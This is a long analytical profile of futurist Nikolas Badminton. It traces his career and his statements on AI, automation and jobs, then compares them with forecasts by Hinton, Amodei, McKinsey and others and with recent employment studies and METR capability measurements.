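# Nikolas Badminton on AI, automation and the future of work

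## Who Nikolas Badminton is and how he came to write about work

Nikolas Badminton is a British-Canadian futurist, author and keynote speaker who lives in Toronto. Companies, trade associations and governments hire him to talk about how technology may change their business over the coming decades, and the future of work is one of his regular subjects. He came to it from marketing and technology consulting, not from labour economics. He expects machines to take over some routine and low-skill jobs, thinks people overestimate the chance that machines will do all human work, and urges organisations to prepare by imagining both good and bad futures.

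### From marketing data to Freelancer.com

In the Think Forward podcast interview *Hope Engineering with Nik Badminton*, he traces his interest in the future to *The Usborne Book of the Future*, which his father gave him when he was eight. He studied applied psychology and computing, and wrote his final-year thesis on checking grammar with single-layer neural networks, very simple ancestors of today's AI systems. He then built large databases that marketers use to decide whom to target. Champions Speakers, an agency that takes bookings for him, lists jobs at Lucent in 1997, then at the software firm Epiphany, the consultancies Detica and Capgemini, and several advertising and digital agencies, including Blast Radius and DDB Canada. He moved to Canada in 2008. He told Think Forward that advertising bored him, and he began giving talks at Vancouver colleges and writing about technology for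 the Huffington Post and Forbes.

He also organised events, including From Now, a one-day conference in East Vancouver in June 2014. About 250 people came, and he gave a talk on sex and technology. *From Now recap the future lives in Vancouver* (2014), published by the local news site Vancouver Is Awesome, called him a "British-born digital strategist". An acquaintance introduced him over drinks, half joking, as a "futurist", and Badminton went home, thought about it and put the word on LinkedIn. By June 2015 it appeared under his name in the business press. Champions Speakers nonetheless places him "at the forefront of foresight strategy" for three decades. According to the agency's own list, he spent most of the first two decades on marketing data and advertising, although one entry, for 2006, includes the word "futurist".

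In 2014 he became regional director for North America at Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post projects and freelancers compete for them. He appears as the company's North American contact in a press release of 3 November that year, *Freelancer appoints Pete Cooper acquires SydStart* (2014). He combined the job with his work as a futurist. The conference biography in Startupfest's *Nik Badminton* lists him as "Regional Director and Futurist", and according to the Meetup listing for his London talk on how technology would change work and family life, Freelancer was to provide the refreshments. Freelancer was his last job before he became a full-time futurist. He told Think Forward that he based his keynotes on the presentation format of the company's chief executive, Matt Barrie, which he remembers as easy to understand and "kind of epic".

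### The Freelancer.com article

His early writing on work dates from that job. *The Future of Work and How Millennials are Changing the World* (Badminton, 2015) reviews Freelancer.com's data for 2014. He published it in the Huffington Post, and a British Columbia technology industry association republished it on 9 January 2015, alongside an advertisement for an evening with Barrie.

The headline figure is that 74% of the site's users were between 18 and 34. The other figures show growth by category from 2013 to 2014. Civil engineering projects rose by more than 136%, accounting by 84%, furniture design by over 132%, creative writing by 157%, and projects involving Pinterest by 394%. Badminton is cheerful about the figures throughout, saying that freelance projects feed families, let people travel, and free them from "restrictive 9-to-5 jobs".

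He gives percentages without the counts behind them, so a reader cannot tell whether the Pinterest figure means thousands of new projects or a few dozen. The 74% figure covers only people who signed up to one website, employers and freelancers together, so it is weak evidence of how young people in general were working. The article also has no data on whether the freelancers earned more than they had in the jobs they were supposedly escaping, or whether they had left such jobs at all.

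The analysis is also not quite his own. In *Fast 50*, posted on Freelancer.com's site on 8 January, Hernandez (2015) presented the same percentages under nearly the same four headings, with the same theme of escape from nine-to-five. Badminton writes that he "asked" Barrie to comment on the data, but Barrie's answer appears word for word in Hernandez's post. The sentence about feeding families and leaving restrictive jobs also appears, almost unchanged, in a Work.Life article by another member of the Freelancer.com team, which suggests that the wording was the company's. Badminton was working for Freelancer.com when his article appeared, and the republished version does not mention this.

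A second article, *The Future of Work* (Badminton, 2015), appeared on business.com in June, subtitled "Freelancing Goes From Rags to Riches". In it, he told American workers that they could sit and worry or "take action and drive their careers forward", and recommended Freelancer.com by name. His byline was "Futurist and Growth Consultant" and did not mention the company. He was careless with figures, putting global spending on contingent workers (freelancers, contractors and temps) at over $3 trillion a year and, two sentences later, companies' worldwide spending on "such contingent labor" at $300 billion, without explaining the tenfold gap.

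### What the articles leave out

Neither article discusses automation. In 2015 Badminton saw the future of work as a change in workers' contracts, from employee to freelancer, with people still doing every task. Much of the later argument about AI depends on four terms that people often confuse with one another.

Automation means a machine or program doing a task that a person used to do, such as software entering invoices in a ledger instead of a clerk. Augmentation means a tool helping a person do a task better or faster, as when the clerk keeps the job and uses the software to process twice as many invoices. Displacement means workers losing jobs, or not being hired, because a machine does the work. It can happen without dismissals, for example when two clerks retire and the firm doesn't replace them because software now enters the invoices. AI exposure is the share of an occupation's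 tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI could help with six of a bookkeeper's ten tasks, the job's exposure is 60%, but the number of bookkeepers could still fall, stay the same or rise over the next five years.

Two weeks after the business.com article, the American freelancers' organisation Freelancers Union posted *Artificial intelligence and the future of freelancing* (2015), about what happens to the workforce once AI can take on tasks "usually reserved for humans". A few years later Policy Horizons Canada (2018), a foresight body within the Canadian government, placed freelancing and automation on a single scale. It runs from a career through full-time, part-time and contract work to the project (average price $200), then the task ($5), the microtask (five cents), "hybrid tasking" shared between a human and an AI, and full automation. The freelance project, which is what Freelancer.com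 sells, is the fifth of the nine steps. On this view, the platforms that free people from nine-to-five jobs also divide those jobs into pieces, and a small, well-specified piece is presumably easier to automate than a whole career.

Badminton had thought about some of this. He had studied neural networks in the 1990s, and in his London talk he asked what technology would do to work and how people could "thrive and survive". But he was writing about a freelancing company's data while on its payroll, and automation was an awkward subject for that company.

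### Dark Futures, Futurist.com and the books

He says his speaking career took off when a next-door neighbour who ran a speaker agency asked whether he could talk about the future of agriculture. He could, because he had worked on dairy farms and his father had run a slaughterhouse. He told Think Forward that he has given more than 450 keynotes since.

Alongside his paid talks, Badminton ran Dark Futures, a series of evenings about how technology might go wrong. BetaKit, a technology news site, covered the November 2015 evening at Hootsuite's Vancouver office, where speakers discussed 3D-printed guns, online horror stories that had led to real violence, and bioterrorism. The 2016 programme on Meetup listed talks on doomsday beliefs, debt, bad online teaching and the comforts of a "soft dystopia", including one by Badminton on journalism and truth. Job losses were not a main topic on either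 evening. The series later moved east with him, and Danaylov (2019) posted his own closing speech from a Toronto edition as *Nikola Danaylov at Dark Futures*.

In 2021 Badminton acquired Futurist.com, a foresight consultancy that Glen Hiemstra had founded in 1993, and became its Chief Futurist. He also advised on *The Age of A.I.*, an eight-part documentary series hosted by Robert Downey Jr. In *Planning for multiple futures at once*, an interview with the professional association ISACA before its November 2021 conference, he described a chapter he had written, "Start with Dystopia", about accepting that terrible futures are possible, and said he was expanding it into a book. Bloomsbury published *Facing Our Futures* in 2023. It sets out the Positive Dystopia Canvas, a tool that helps teams strengthen their plans by imagining how badly things could go. His next book, *The Hope Engineer's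 Playbook*, which Page Two published on 23 September 2026, teaches leaders to treat hope as a source of energy for change.

### What a futurist does

Futurists call their work strategic foresight, the practice of exploring several possible futures to make better plans now. On Futurist.com, Badminton (2022) divides it into three activities. A futurist first scans for signals, which are present-day events, inventions or statistics that may be early evidence of a larger change. Badminton most values weak signals, which are early and speculative, and accepts that many will come to nothing. The futurist then groups similar signals to identify trends, the general directions in which things are moving. The last activity is writing scenarios, each a worked-out story of one possible future. A planner writes several to see what an organisation has failed to consider.

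His example is farm machinery. He sees in the signals about electric vehicles a trend that they will replace petrol and diesel ones, first for personal use and then in industry. But a tractor has to haul for ten hours or more a day, which the batteries of 2022 could not do, so he thought electric heavy machinery was unlikely to become widespread within five to ten years. He then writes a scenario in which a farm in 2035 runs electric machinery on its own solar power and stores the energy in portable charging stations. The planner works through the consequences under headings such as finance, regulation and culture.

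Nobody can judge that scenario right or wrong, because Badminton only asked what would follow if farms no longer ran on diesel in 2035. He also makes forecasts, which commit him to an outcome by a date and which others can score afterwards. In Gulf News' *Will AI be smarter than humans?* he said that vertical farming (growing crops indoors in stacked layers) would be "one of the biggest agricultural industries in the world by 2035". People can test that claim once they decide how big "one of the biggest" is.

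Badminton is wary of forecasts in principle. He wrote in 2022 that predictions fix a biased outcome in advance and that organisations should revisit their picture of the future at least once a year. London Business School's *How to be a futurist and safeguard your business* instead holds that the major trends are usually fairly obvious and that boardrooms argue mostly about timing. In practice, Badminton is closer to this view. His statement that "Electric vehicles will replace internal combustion engine vehicles" is a prediction, although he calls it a trend and gives no date. It also matters whether his remarks about jobs are scenarios for planners to consider or claims about what will happen.

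### What he sells, and what that does to the record

Almost everything on record about Badminton comes from him or from people with a reason to like him. The sources are his articles and books, many interviews and podcasts, and the descriptions that he and his agencies write to sell his talks. These descriptions are the least reliable. According to Schulich ExecEd's *Nikolas Badminton*, a business school's page about him, he has worked with leaders at over 300 organisations. *Explore the Future of Work with Nikolas Badminton*, the Futurist.com page for his keynote on the subject, gives the number as over 400 in one paragraph and over 300 in another. Page Two puts it at over 600. None of these sources defines what counts as working with an organisation, and a single speech may be enough.

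Badminton's keynote page is aimed at executives. He offers them "more equitable, engaged and profitable futures", along with coaching, workshops and regular reports on signals and trends. The page also includes a claim that organisations with strategic foresight have 33% higher profitability and 200% higher growth than average, without naming the study. Even if the figures are right, they don't show that foresight causes the profits, since a profitable company can more easily afford a foresight team.

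This gives him an incentive to believe that AI will bring large but manageable change. An executive who expected AI to do all the work soon, or to change nothing, would have little use for a workshop on preparing staff. The incentive is not evidence against his view, which may be true, but it helps explain why his material focuses on what leaders can do and offers less to workers whose jobs are in question.

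Independent reporting does little to correct for this. Vancouver Is Awesome and BetaKit described his events, and the Gulf News piece is a friendly profile. Danaylov, who runs Singularity Weblog, had spoken at Dark Futures and counts Badminton as a friend. He interviewed Badminton about the first book in 2023, for *Nikolas Badminton on Facing Our Futures*. Still, the interviews are the best evidence of what Badminton thinks, because in them he has to answer questions about jobs in his own words and sometimes names the occupations he expects to disappear.

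## What he has said about AI and jobs since 2016

Badminton was talking publicly about AI and work within a year of the Freelancer.com articles. Since then, his forecast has changed less than how he presents it. He has long expected machines to take over low-skill work, and he has mostly been relaxed about it.

### Cheerful predictions, 2015 to 2017

In *Vancity Futures* (2017), his column for the Vancouver news site Daily Hive, Badminton made predictions for 2016. The site dates the column 2017, but he must have written it at the end of 2015, because he looks forward to a sporting event in October 2016. He expected AI to find opportunities in the 2.5 quintillion bytes of data that people were creating each day. He thought it inevitable that people would eventually stop driving and "be chauffeured" by their cars. His argument was safety, since about 35,000 people a year were dying on American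 roads. He wrote about driving as a chore for car owners and did not mention people who drive for a living.

The following spring Communitech (2016), a technology hub in Ontario's Waterloo region, interviewed him for its podcast before a conference where he was due to speak. They discussed AI, which Communitech called "a favourite topic" of his, and how it would disrupt the ways people work, learn, live and play. Communitech's introduction contains no forecast, and the best guide to his thinking at the time is a column he wrote some months later.

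In BetaKit's *Futurist Optimist* (2017), he said that over the next three to five years, AI with a narrow focus on banking decisions, driving and low-skill jobs "will pay dividends". He cited a report by the Brookfield Institute, a Toronto research body, that found 42% of Canadian jobs were at high risk of "being affected by automation". That figure is closer to a measure of exposure than a count of jobs lost. He also repeated the institute's point that automation was moving beyond routine manual work into tasks such as driving and conducting job interviews. He listed the five high-risk occupations that employed the most Canadians: retail salespeople, administrative assistants, food counter attendants, cashiers and transport truck drivers.

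"It's not necessarily a bad thing," he wrote, because Canadians could go on to do more valuable work and would take continuing education more seriously. He expected growth in defining ethics for algorithms, cleaning data and what he called "transformation development". He also suggested that companies might appoint a "chief artificial intelligence officer", and many have since done so. His argument has a problem of scale, because the new jobs were for specialists, while the five occupations at risk were among the largest in the country. He did not explain how a cashier would move into one of the new jobs, or who would pay for the training.

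### Working under software, 2018 to 2021

Some of the talks he was selling in 2018 were darker. Speakers Bureau of Canada's *Nikolas Badminton*, an agency's catalogue of his talks, advertised one on why automation would "change the HR profession forever", with the disruption coming from "unbiased computers and artificial intelligence". This went beyond his 2017 forecast, since human resources is an office profession, not low-skill work. "Unbiased" is doubtful, because software that learns from a company's past hiring decisions can learn the prejudices in them. Badminton presumably knew this, as he also offered a talk that covered ethics and equality in AI.

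A third talk was about how people would survive "under the API". An API is an interface through which one program gives instructions to another, and people use the phrase for workers, such as ride-hailing drivers, who take orders from software instead of a manager. These workers still have jobs, but they have lost some control over how they do them.

He returned to the subject in a webinar, probably in May 2021, which American Express reported in *digital transcendence and bionic businesses*. Badminton wanted more companies to become "bionic businesses", which track and use data on behaviour, study how people think, and share knowledge through networks. He recognised that "bionic" might make people imagine machines taking over at work, and said the future was more about coexistence. His example, the shift to remote work during the pandemic, is weak because people who work over video calls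 are still doing their jobs, which tells us little about whether software will do those jobs later.

In the same webinar he said that companies needed to think carefully about surveillance of workers and consumers. He said that people who work for a company or generate data on its platforms "should own that data", but did not explain how a company could respect that ownership while also tracking behaviour to become bionic.

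### The jobs he expects to disappear

His most specific statement about jobs is in the Gulf News interview. The page has no year, but the interview most likely dates from 2022 or early 2023. Badminton cites an investment figure for 2021, and the interviewer says Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning about AI came "almost a decade ago". Neither of them mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

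The interviewer asked whether machines would ever replace humans in the workplace. Badminton began by citing other people's estimate that AI would replace around 400 million jobs, which he neither endorsed nor disputed. He then said he hoped a machine would take over collecting data and putting it on spreadsheets, and would also write the account of what the data meant. He did not say what would happen to the people who now spend their days on this work.

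He was more definite about low-skill occupations, which he thought machines would probably replace. His examples were "quick service restaurant food preparation, driving trucks and taxis, and retail assistants". Fast-food workers, truck drivers and shop workers were also on the list he had taken from the Brookfield Institute for BetaKit, which included administrative assistants and cashiers but not taxi drivers. The overlap suggests he was still using that Canadian report, by then several years old, though he may have reached the same conclusion independently.

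He expected some taxi drivers to keep working because people would pay extra for a human at the wheel, as "a service rather than something that is just normal". This is plausible, because if driverless rides become cheap, a human driver can charge more to passengers who want conversation, help with luggage or somebody to trust. But a premium service has fewer customers than an ordinary one, so most drivers would still need other work. The same reasoning could apply to shops and restaurants, where some customers already pay for attention, but he did not extend it to them.

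Finally, he said that "the absolute automation of human jobs has been overestimated" and that people live in a world of "Human and the Machine". These statements are consistent. At its strongest, his view is that machines will take over most of the work in some low-skill occupations and the dull parts of many others, while people keep the rest and do it with better tools.

Badminton's forecast would hold whether machines did half of today's work or a twentieth of it, because both fall well short of "absolute automation". He gave no proportion and no date, so nobody can score the forecast as they could his claim about vertical farming in 2035. He also sorted jobs by skill, but his own spreadsheet example does not fit. Compiling a report usually takes more schooling than serving in a shop, yet it was the work he most wanted a machine to do.

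### Job transformation

He set out the hopeful half of the argument more fully in The Futurist's October 2023 podcast episode *Facing Our Futures*, which shares its title with his first book. The published transcript is garbled, with misspelt names and passages that start mid-sentence, so it is a better guide to his argument than to his wording.

He accepted that AI would eliminate some jobs, but expected most of the change to be in the tasks people do at work. He expected new occupations and industries that nobody can yet picture to appear, as they had after earlier technologies. Machines would take over repetitive tasks, and creativity, empathy and critical thinking would become more valuable. The hard part would be retraining people in time. He thought the societies that did best after 2035 would be those that used AI to extend what people can do, rather than only to replace them.

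The appeal to history is the best part of this case. Farming once employed most people in countries where it now employs very few, and the descendants of those farm workers mostly found other jobs. But Badminton said in the same interview that technology was now advancing at an unprecedented pace. If he is right, the history is less reassuring, because a new industry may take twenty years to grow and a truck driver who loses his job needs another within months.

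The argument also depends on machines staying worse than people at the work people are supposed to move into. If AI became as good as people at invention and judgement, employers could give it the new jobs too. Badminton's reassurance about jobs therefore rests partly on his opinion of machine intelligence, which he has explained in much less detail.

### Whether machines will surpass people

The Gulf News interviewer opened with Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Badminton laughed and said, "Hawking always loved a good joke." He made an exception for war, where he thought people must not hand over the decision to "hit the button". Otherwise he considered machines surpassing human intelligence "overstretched as an idea". He gave no reason, and the interviewer did not ask for one, writing instead that he "should know" and listing some of his clients.

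He comes closer to giving a reason in The Futurist. He seems to have argued that more data and knowledge make it possible to understand more complex systems, but that there will be no moment when everything is known and intelligence becomes infinite. That is a fair objection to the wilder accounts of a technological singularity, an imagined point at which machine progress goes beyond human understanding. But it doesn't answer Hawking, because a machine could outperform people at most paid work without being infinitely intelligent, just as a chess program can beat every human player without playing perfectly.

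In March 2026 he posted a short, humorous animation in which he steps out of a cryochamber in 2150 and meets the building's caretaker, a robot with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). The cartoon isn't good evidence that he has changed his mind.

### Short-term thinking, surveillance and community

Badminton criticizes modern society as well as commenting on jobs, and readers can easily mistake his social criticism for a warning about automation. In the Gulf News interview, for example, he had just listed the jobs that machines would replace when the interviewer asked what people should be thinking about. His answer included no advice for workers such as taxi drivers. He talked instead about resilience, sustainability and the Seventh Generation Principle, an Indigenous idea that people should judge a decision by its effects seven generations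 later. He said people had become "more myopic" and had forgotten to think as communities.

Most of his other complaints in the interview also have causes other than automation. He blames the loss of community partly on housing, which leaves people "living in boxes in the sky where we do not talk to each other". He objects to technology companies that build everything around profit and subscriptions, which turns people into users. He attributes short-term thinking to managers who prefer quick fixes, and it harms investment and planning whether or not a company automates.

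His strongest language about social harm concerns social media. In one of the 2018 talks listed in the Speakers Bureau of Canada catalogue, he offered to explain how "childhood, family and community" were being "altered and manipulated for profit" by algorithms that shape people's emotions and devices that record their movements. The description contains no forecast about employment.

He has said little about inequality that bears on jobs. He told Gulf News that a smart city should be "equitable and egalitarian", and in The Futurist he wanted wide access to new technology so that the benefits would not go only to a few. In neither case did he say that automation would widen the gap between owners and workers, or between well-paid and badly paid staff. The harms he does connect with machines at work are the loss of low-skill jobs, the need to retrain, and the use of software to monitor and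 direct workers.

### From dystopia to hope

During the years of Dark Futures and the "Start with Dystopia" chapter, Badminton was best known for asking audiences to imagine how badly things could go. He now calls himself a "Hope Engineer". The change was gradual. He had already called himself an optimist in the title of the 2017 column, and he said "Hope is nothing without imagination" when he discussed *Facing Our Futures* with Singularity Weblog in 2023.

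Three keynotes he offered for 2024, Hope Engineering, Supercharge Innovation and Exponential Humanity, show the new emphasis. He advertised them on *Explore the Future of Work with Nikolas Badminton*, which also has older material about the pandemic, hybrid work and the "great resignation", the wave of people leaving their jobs in 2021 and 2022. Exponential Humanity, the AI talk, covered automation across industries and the skills an organisation needs, and he promised it would show how AI could "drive productivity". In September 2025 he posted a talk on the future of work to 2030 and beyond. It dealt with AI's effect on employee agency (how far staff can set their own course) and with a multigenerational workforce that wants more autonomy and trust.

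By July 2026, another speaker agency, NSB, listed five of his talks in *Nikolas Badminton*, including "The A.I. Leader: Create Incredible Productivity, Profit & Growth". The talk was meant to help executives look "beyond the hype" and see how their workforce would "supercharge their capabilities" with AI. By then, his own slogan described a shift "from hype to hope".

"Supercharge" refers to augmenting workers, but a company that gives its staff better tools may still stop replacing those who leave. None of the five NSB descriptions mentions layoffs, entry-level jobs or AI agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision), though Badminton may well discuss all three on stage.

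### A revised forecast or a new message

The change may mean that Badminton has become more optimistic about jobs, or that he has found a better way to present much the same forecast to executives.

He does not seem to have revised his forecast. In the keynote descriptions from 2024 onwards, he does not withdraw any of the occupations on his list, estimate how many jobs AI will create, or point to evidence that changed his mind. His forecast in the 2023 podcast is also much like the one in the 2017 column, with machines taking some of the less skilled work and people retraining for something better. He does seem to have raised his estimate of AI's importance, since he described it in the 2024 material as having moved from academic research into a "real-world powerhouse". Yet he says less about displacement than before, although AI's greater importance would be a reason to say more.

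*Explore the Future of Work with Nikolas Badminton* provides direct evidence for the second explanation. It describes his 2024 keynotes as building on his experience and "the needs he is seeing in the clients". Those clients are mostly executives and event organisers, who decide whether to book him.

Some of the contrast arises because Gulf News asked him directly about jobs, while a keynote description is an advertisement. Comparing two advertisements is fairer. In 2018 Speakers Bureau of Canada advertised him with the lines "It's not what you want to hear. It's what you need to hear." Its catalogue included plenty of business opportunity, but also survival under the API and the manipulation of families for profit. In 2026 NSB advertised him to the same sort of customer with themes of productivity, profit and hope. The message did change, but the texts give little sign that a new forecast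 prompted it.

He may be sincere about this. After years of frightening audiences, he could reasonably have concluded that frightened people plan badly. But that would be a judgement about how to motivate managers, and it would not make a truck driver's job any safer than when he spoke to Gulf News.

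## How his claims compare with other forecasts and the evidence

Badminton expects more job losses than the economists who think the labor market will adjust, and fewer than the AI researchers who foresee mass unemployment. He rarely gives numbers or dates, so the best way to test his view against theirs is to compare what each implies about measurable outcomes.

### Mass unemployment or adjustment

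Geoffrey Hinton, the British computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on machine learning, thinks mass unemployment is likely. He explained why in a discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders, reported by Fore (2025) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right*. Technology companies are investing roughly a trillion dollars in data centres and chips, and Hinton thinks one of the main ways they can recoup the money is by selling AI "that will do the work of workers much cheaper". He accepts that AI will create jobs, but expects far fewer than it eliminates. His argument relies on what investors expect, and they may be wrong. Hinton is also less certain than the headlines about him suggest. He compared forecasting to driving in fog, with a clear view for a year or two and "no idea what's going to happen" in ten years.

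Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told CNN in May 2025 that by 2030 AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and might push American unemployment to 20%, according to The Next Web's *Starmer tells UK to ‘push past’ AI job fears* (2025). This is more specific than Badminton's claims, which don't give a group of workers, a proportion or a deadline, although Amodei says only that the losses could happen. He also sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in people thinking it powerful.

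"Future Shock?", a 2017 study from the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, was an early Canadian paper that argued that the labour market could adjust to automation. Rosalie Wyonch, a policy analyst at the institute, summarised the argument in *Don't Worry About the Robots, Canada* (2017). She wrote that "robots replace skills, not jobs", that automation usually takes over parts of a job gradually, and that it also creates occupations. Her best evidence is that over the previous thirty years the share of Canadians in occupations at low risk of automation had grown steadily while the share in high-risk occupations had shrunk, without mass unemployment.

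Wyonch also found that industries with a high concentration of vulnerable jobs accounted for only 1.7% of Canadian employment, or 310,000 jobs. The Brookfield Institute's figure, which Badminton quoted the same year, was 42%. The two are compatible because Wyonch classified whole industries rather than individual jobs. A cashier or an office administrator may be easy to automate and still work in a hospital or a university, where most other jobs are not. Industries at low risk made up 27.5% of employment, and the remaining 70% or so was in industries between the two. Five years before ChatGPT was released, Wyonch also listed lawyers and engineers among the safer occupations.

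Economists at the French finance ministry are more tentative. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes how AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but can also make workers more productive, which encourages firms to hire. The economists note that new jobs made up for lost ones in previous technological revolutions. But they think nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because the data cover too short a period and firms' use of AI is still modest.

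Badminton agrees with Wyonch that machines mostly take over parts of jobs and that new occupations will appear. He is closer to Hinton on some low-skill occupations, where he expects machines to replace the workers. All three expect some new jobs but mainly disagree about whether there will be enough. Hinton would look right if the share of adults in work fell for several years while the economy kept growing, and Wyonch would if employment fell in exposed occupations and recovered elsewhere. Badminton's forecast is vague enough to fit either result.

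### The 400 million figure

Badminton named no source for the estimate of 400 million jobs that he passed on to Gulf News. It probably comes from *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, a 2017 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey. The institute estimated that automation could displace about 400 million workers, 15% of the world's workforce, between 2016 and 2030.

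Badminton's version differs from the original in several ways. The institute was writing about all automation, including industrial robots, not only AI. It said automation "could" displace 400 million workers, which was the middle of three scenarios. If firms adopted the technology slowly, automation would displace only about 10 million workers, and if they adopted it very fast, 800 million. The middle scenario also covers fourteen years, so it means displacing roughly 1% of the world's workers a year.

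The number of workers displaced can differ from the net number of jobs lost. If a supermarket installs self-checkouts and dismisses a cashier, she counts as displaced even if another shop hires her as a cashier or she retrains for a different occupation, such as care assistant. The economy has a net loss of jobs only if fewer are created than destroyed.

In McKinsey's middle scenario, automation displaces about 400 million workers, but only about 75 million of them have to move to a different type of occupation. McKinsey also estimates that rising incomes, ageing populations and investment will create demand for 555 million to 890 million additional jobs. Even the lower figure is 155 million more than the number of displaced workers, so McKinsey, the probable source of the alarming number, forecast a net gain. But the new jobs depend partly on governments and companies choosing to spend more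 on things like construction and energy, and a growing population needs additional jobs anyway.

The same research partly supports Badminton's view that people overestimate "absolute automation". The institute found that existing technology could fully automate only about 5% of occupations, while in 60% of occupations it could automate about 30% of the activities. Most workers would therefore keep their jobs, but their work would change. However, these estimates were based on the technology of 2017, which could not write a usable report or a working program. Badminton's position would be weaker if a new study found that machines could now do every task in, say, a quarter of occupations, and much weaker if employers in those occupations had also stopped hiring.

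### Drivers, cooks and shop workers

Driving technology has moved in the direction Badminton expected when he put drivers on his list. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. In 2025 Aurora began commercial runs with driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, although it soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request.

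These services show that a machine can do the job on some roads. They are weak evidence about employment, because the United States has about two million heavy truck drivers and a company can open a driverless route without dismissing any of them. A better test would be whether the number of working taxi drivers falls faster in cities with driverless taxis than in similar cities without them, as Badminton's forecast implies. For his guess that human drivers will become a premium service to be right, passengers would also have to pay more for them.

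The main studies of AI and employment contain little evidence about cooks and shop assistants. They usually rank occupations by how much of the work language models can do, and a language model cannot cook food or stack shelves. So a fall in restaurant jobs caused by kitchen robots would not appear in them as an effect of AI.

### Junior office workers

The clearest signs of change so far are among young office workers, a group Amodei singled out but Badminton did not include in the list he gave Gulf News. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and the researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

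From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who worked in the exposed occupations at the start, 89 did at the end, and there would have been 110 if those occupations had grown as fast as the rest. The study's headline figure of 19% is how far 89 is below 110, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

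The other results are much less alarming. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, and the gap opened because firms hired fewer beginners. If AI is the reason, this is still displacement, but it affects people looking for jobs at these firms rather than those already employed there.

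Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude. In occupations where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This fits Badminton's belief that the outcome depends on whether firms use AI to extend people's abilities or to replace them.

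The three economists don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Young people's employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference halved to 9 points once the economists accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they added interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Adjusting for the share of graduates may remove the effect of a different cause, such as a poor market for graduates, or part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at what universities teach.

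Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that it is too early to blame AI, because the occupations most exposed to it are also those where people can most easily work from home. Firms may hire fewer beginners because beginners are hard to train over video calls. In the ADP data, adjusting for remote work alone leaves about 15 of the 18 points, so remote work probably isn't the whole explanation. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on administrative records, finds a similar pattern when comparing industries within each state. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mostly because firms hired fewer of them.

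The French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, which Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues wrote for France's central bank, the Banque de France, examines hiring on permanent contracts, the kind most young French people hope to get. It covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since the end of 2022, young people's permanent hires have fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 hires a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are also ending, and firms that use AI intensively do not have significantly more or fewer employees than other firms.

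Researchers in Sweden attributed the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy, but found that in AI-related fields younger people were struggling to get jobs while employment of older workers rose (Örebro University, *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*, 2026).

Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI is a poor substitute for these studies. The count could overstate layoffs caused by AI, because DG Trésor's economists warn that firms sometimes blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons. It could also greatly understate displacement, because it leaves out people who were never hired, and most of the change in the ADP data is in hiring.

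Badminton was probably wrong to use skill level to predict the order in which jobs would disappear. The first visible losses are among beginners in work that people learn from textbooks and do on a screen. His hope that machines would take over spreadsheets and reports was closer to this pattern than his list of low-skill jobs, though he did not present that hope as a forecast about employment.

The ADP data also offer a rough test of whether workers are adjusting. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses among 22- to 25-year-olds, so their total employment fell by only about 2%. Wyonch's view would be more plausible if that gap closed, and Hinton's if the losses spread to people in their thirties and forties or if employers started dismissing exposed workers as well as not hiring them. Amodei's figure of half by 2030 would require a much larger fall than the 11%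 recorded over three and a half years.

### How far machines can go

Badminton's dismissal of machines surpassing human intelligence as "overstretched" has held up poorly, at least for work whose results a computer can check. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. It found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

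The same tests partly support Badminton on judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by rewarding correct answers, but this is harder for tasks such as choosing a research project, where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

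A horizon of, say, 24 hours also wouldn't mean that a model could replace an employee for three working days. It would fail half the tasks of that length, and someone would have to check its work to find the failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. For example, code can pass every test and still be too untidy for a colleague to use.

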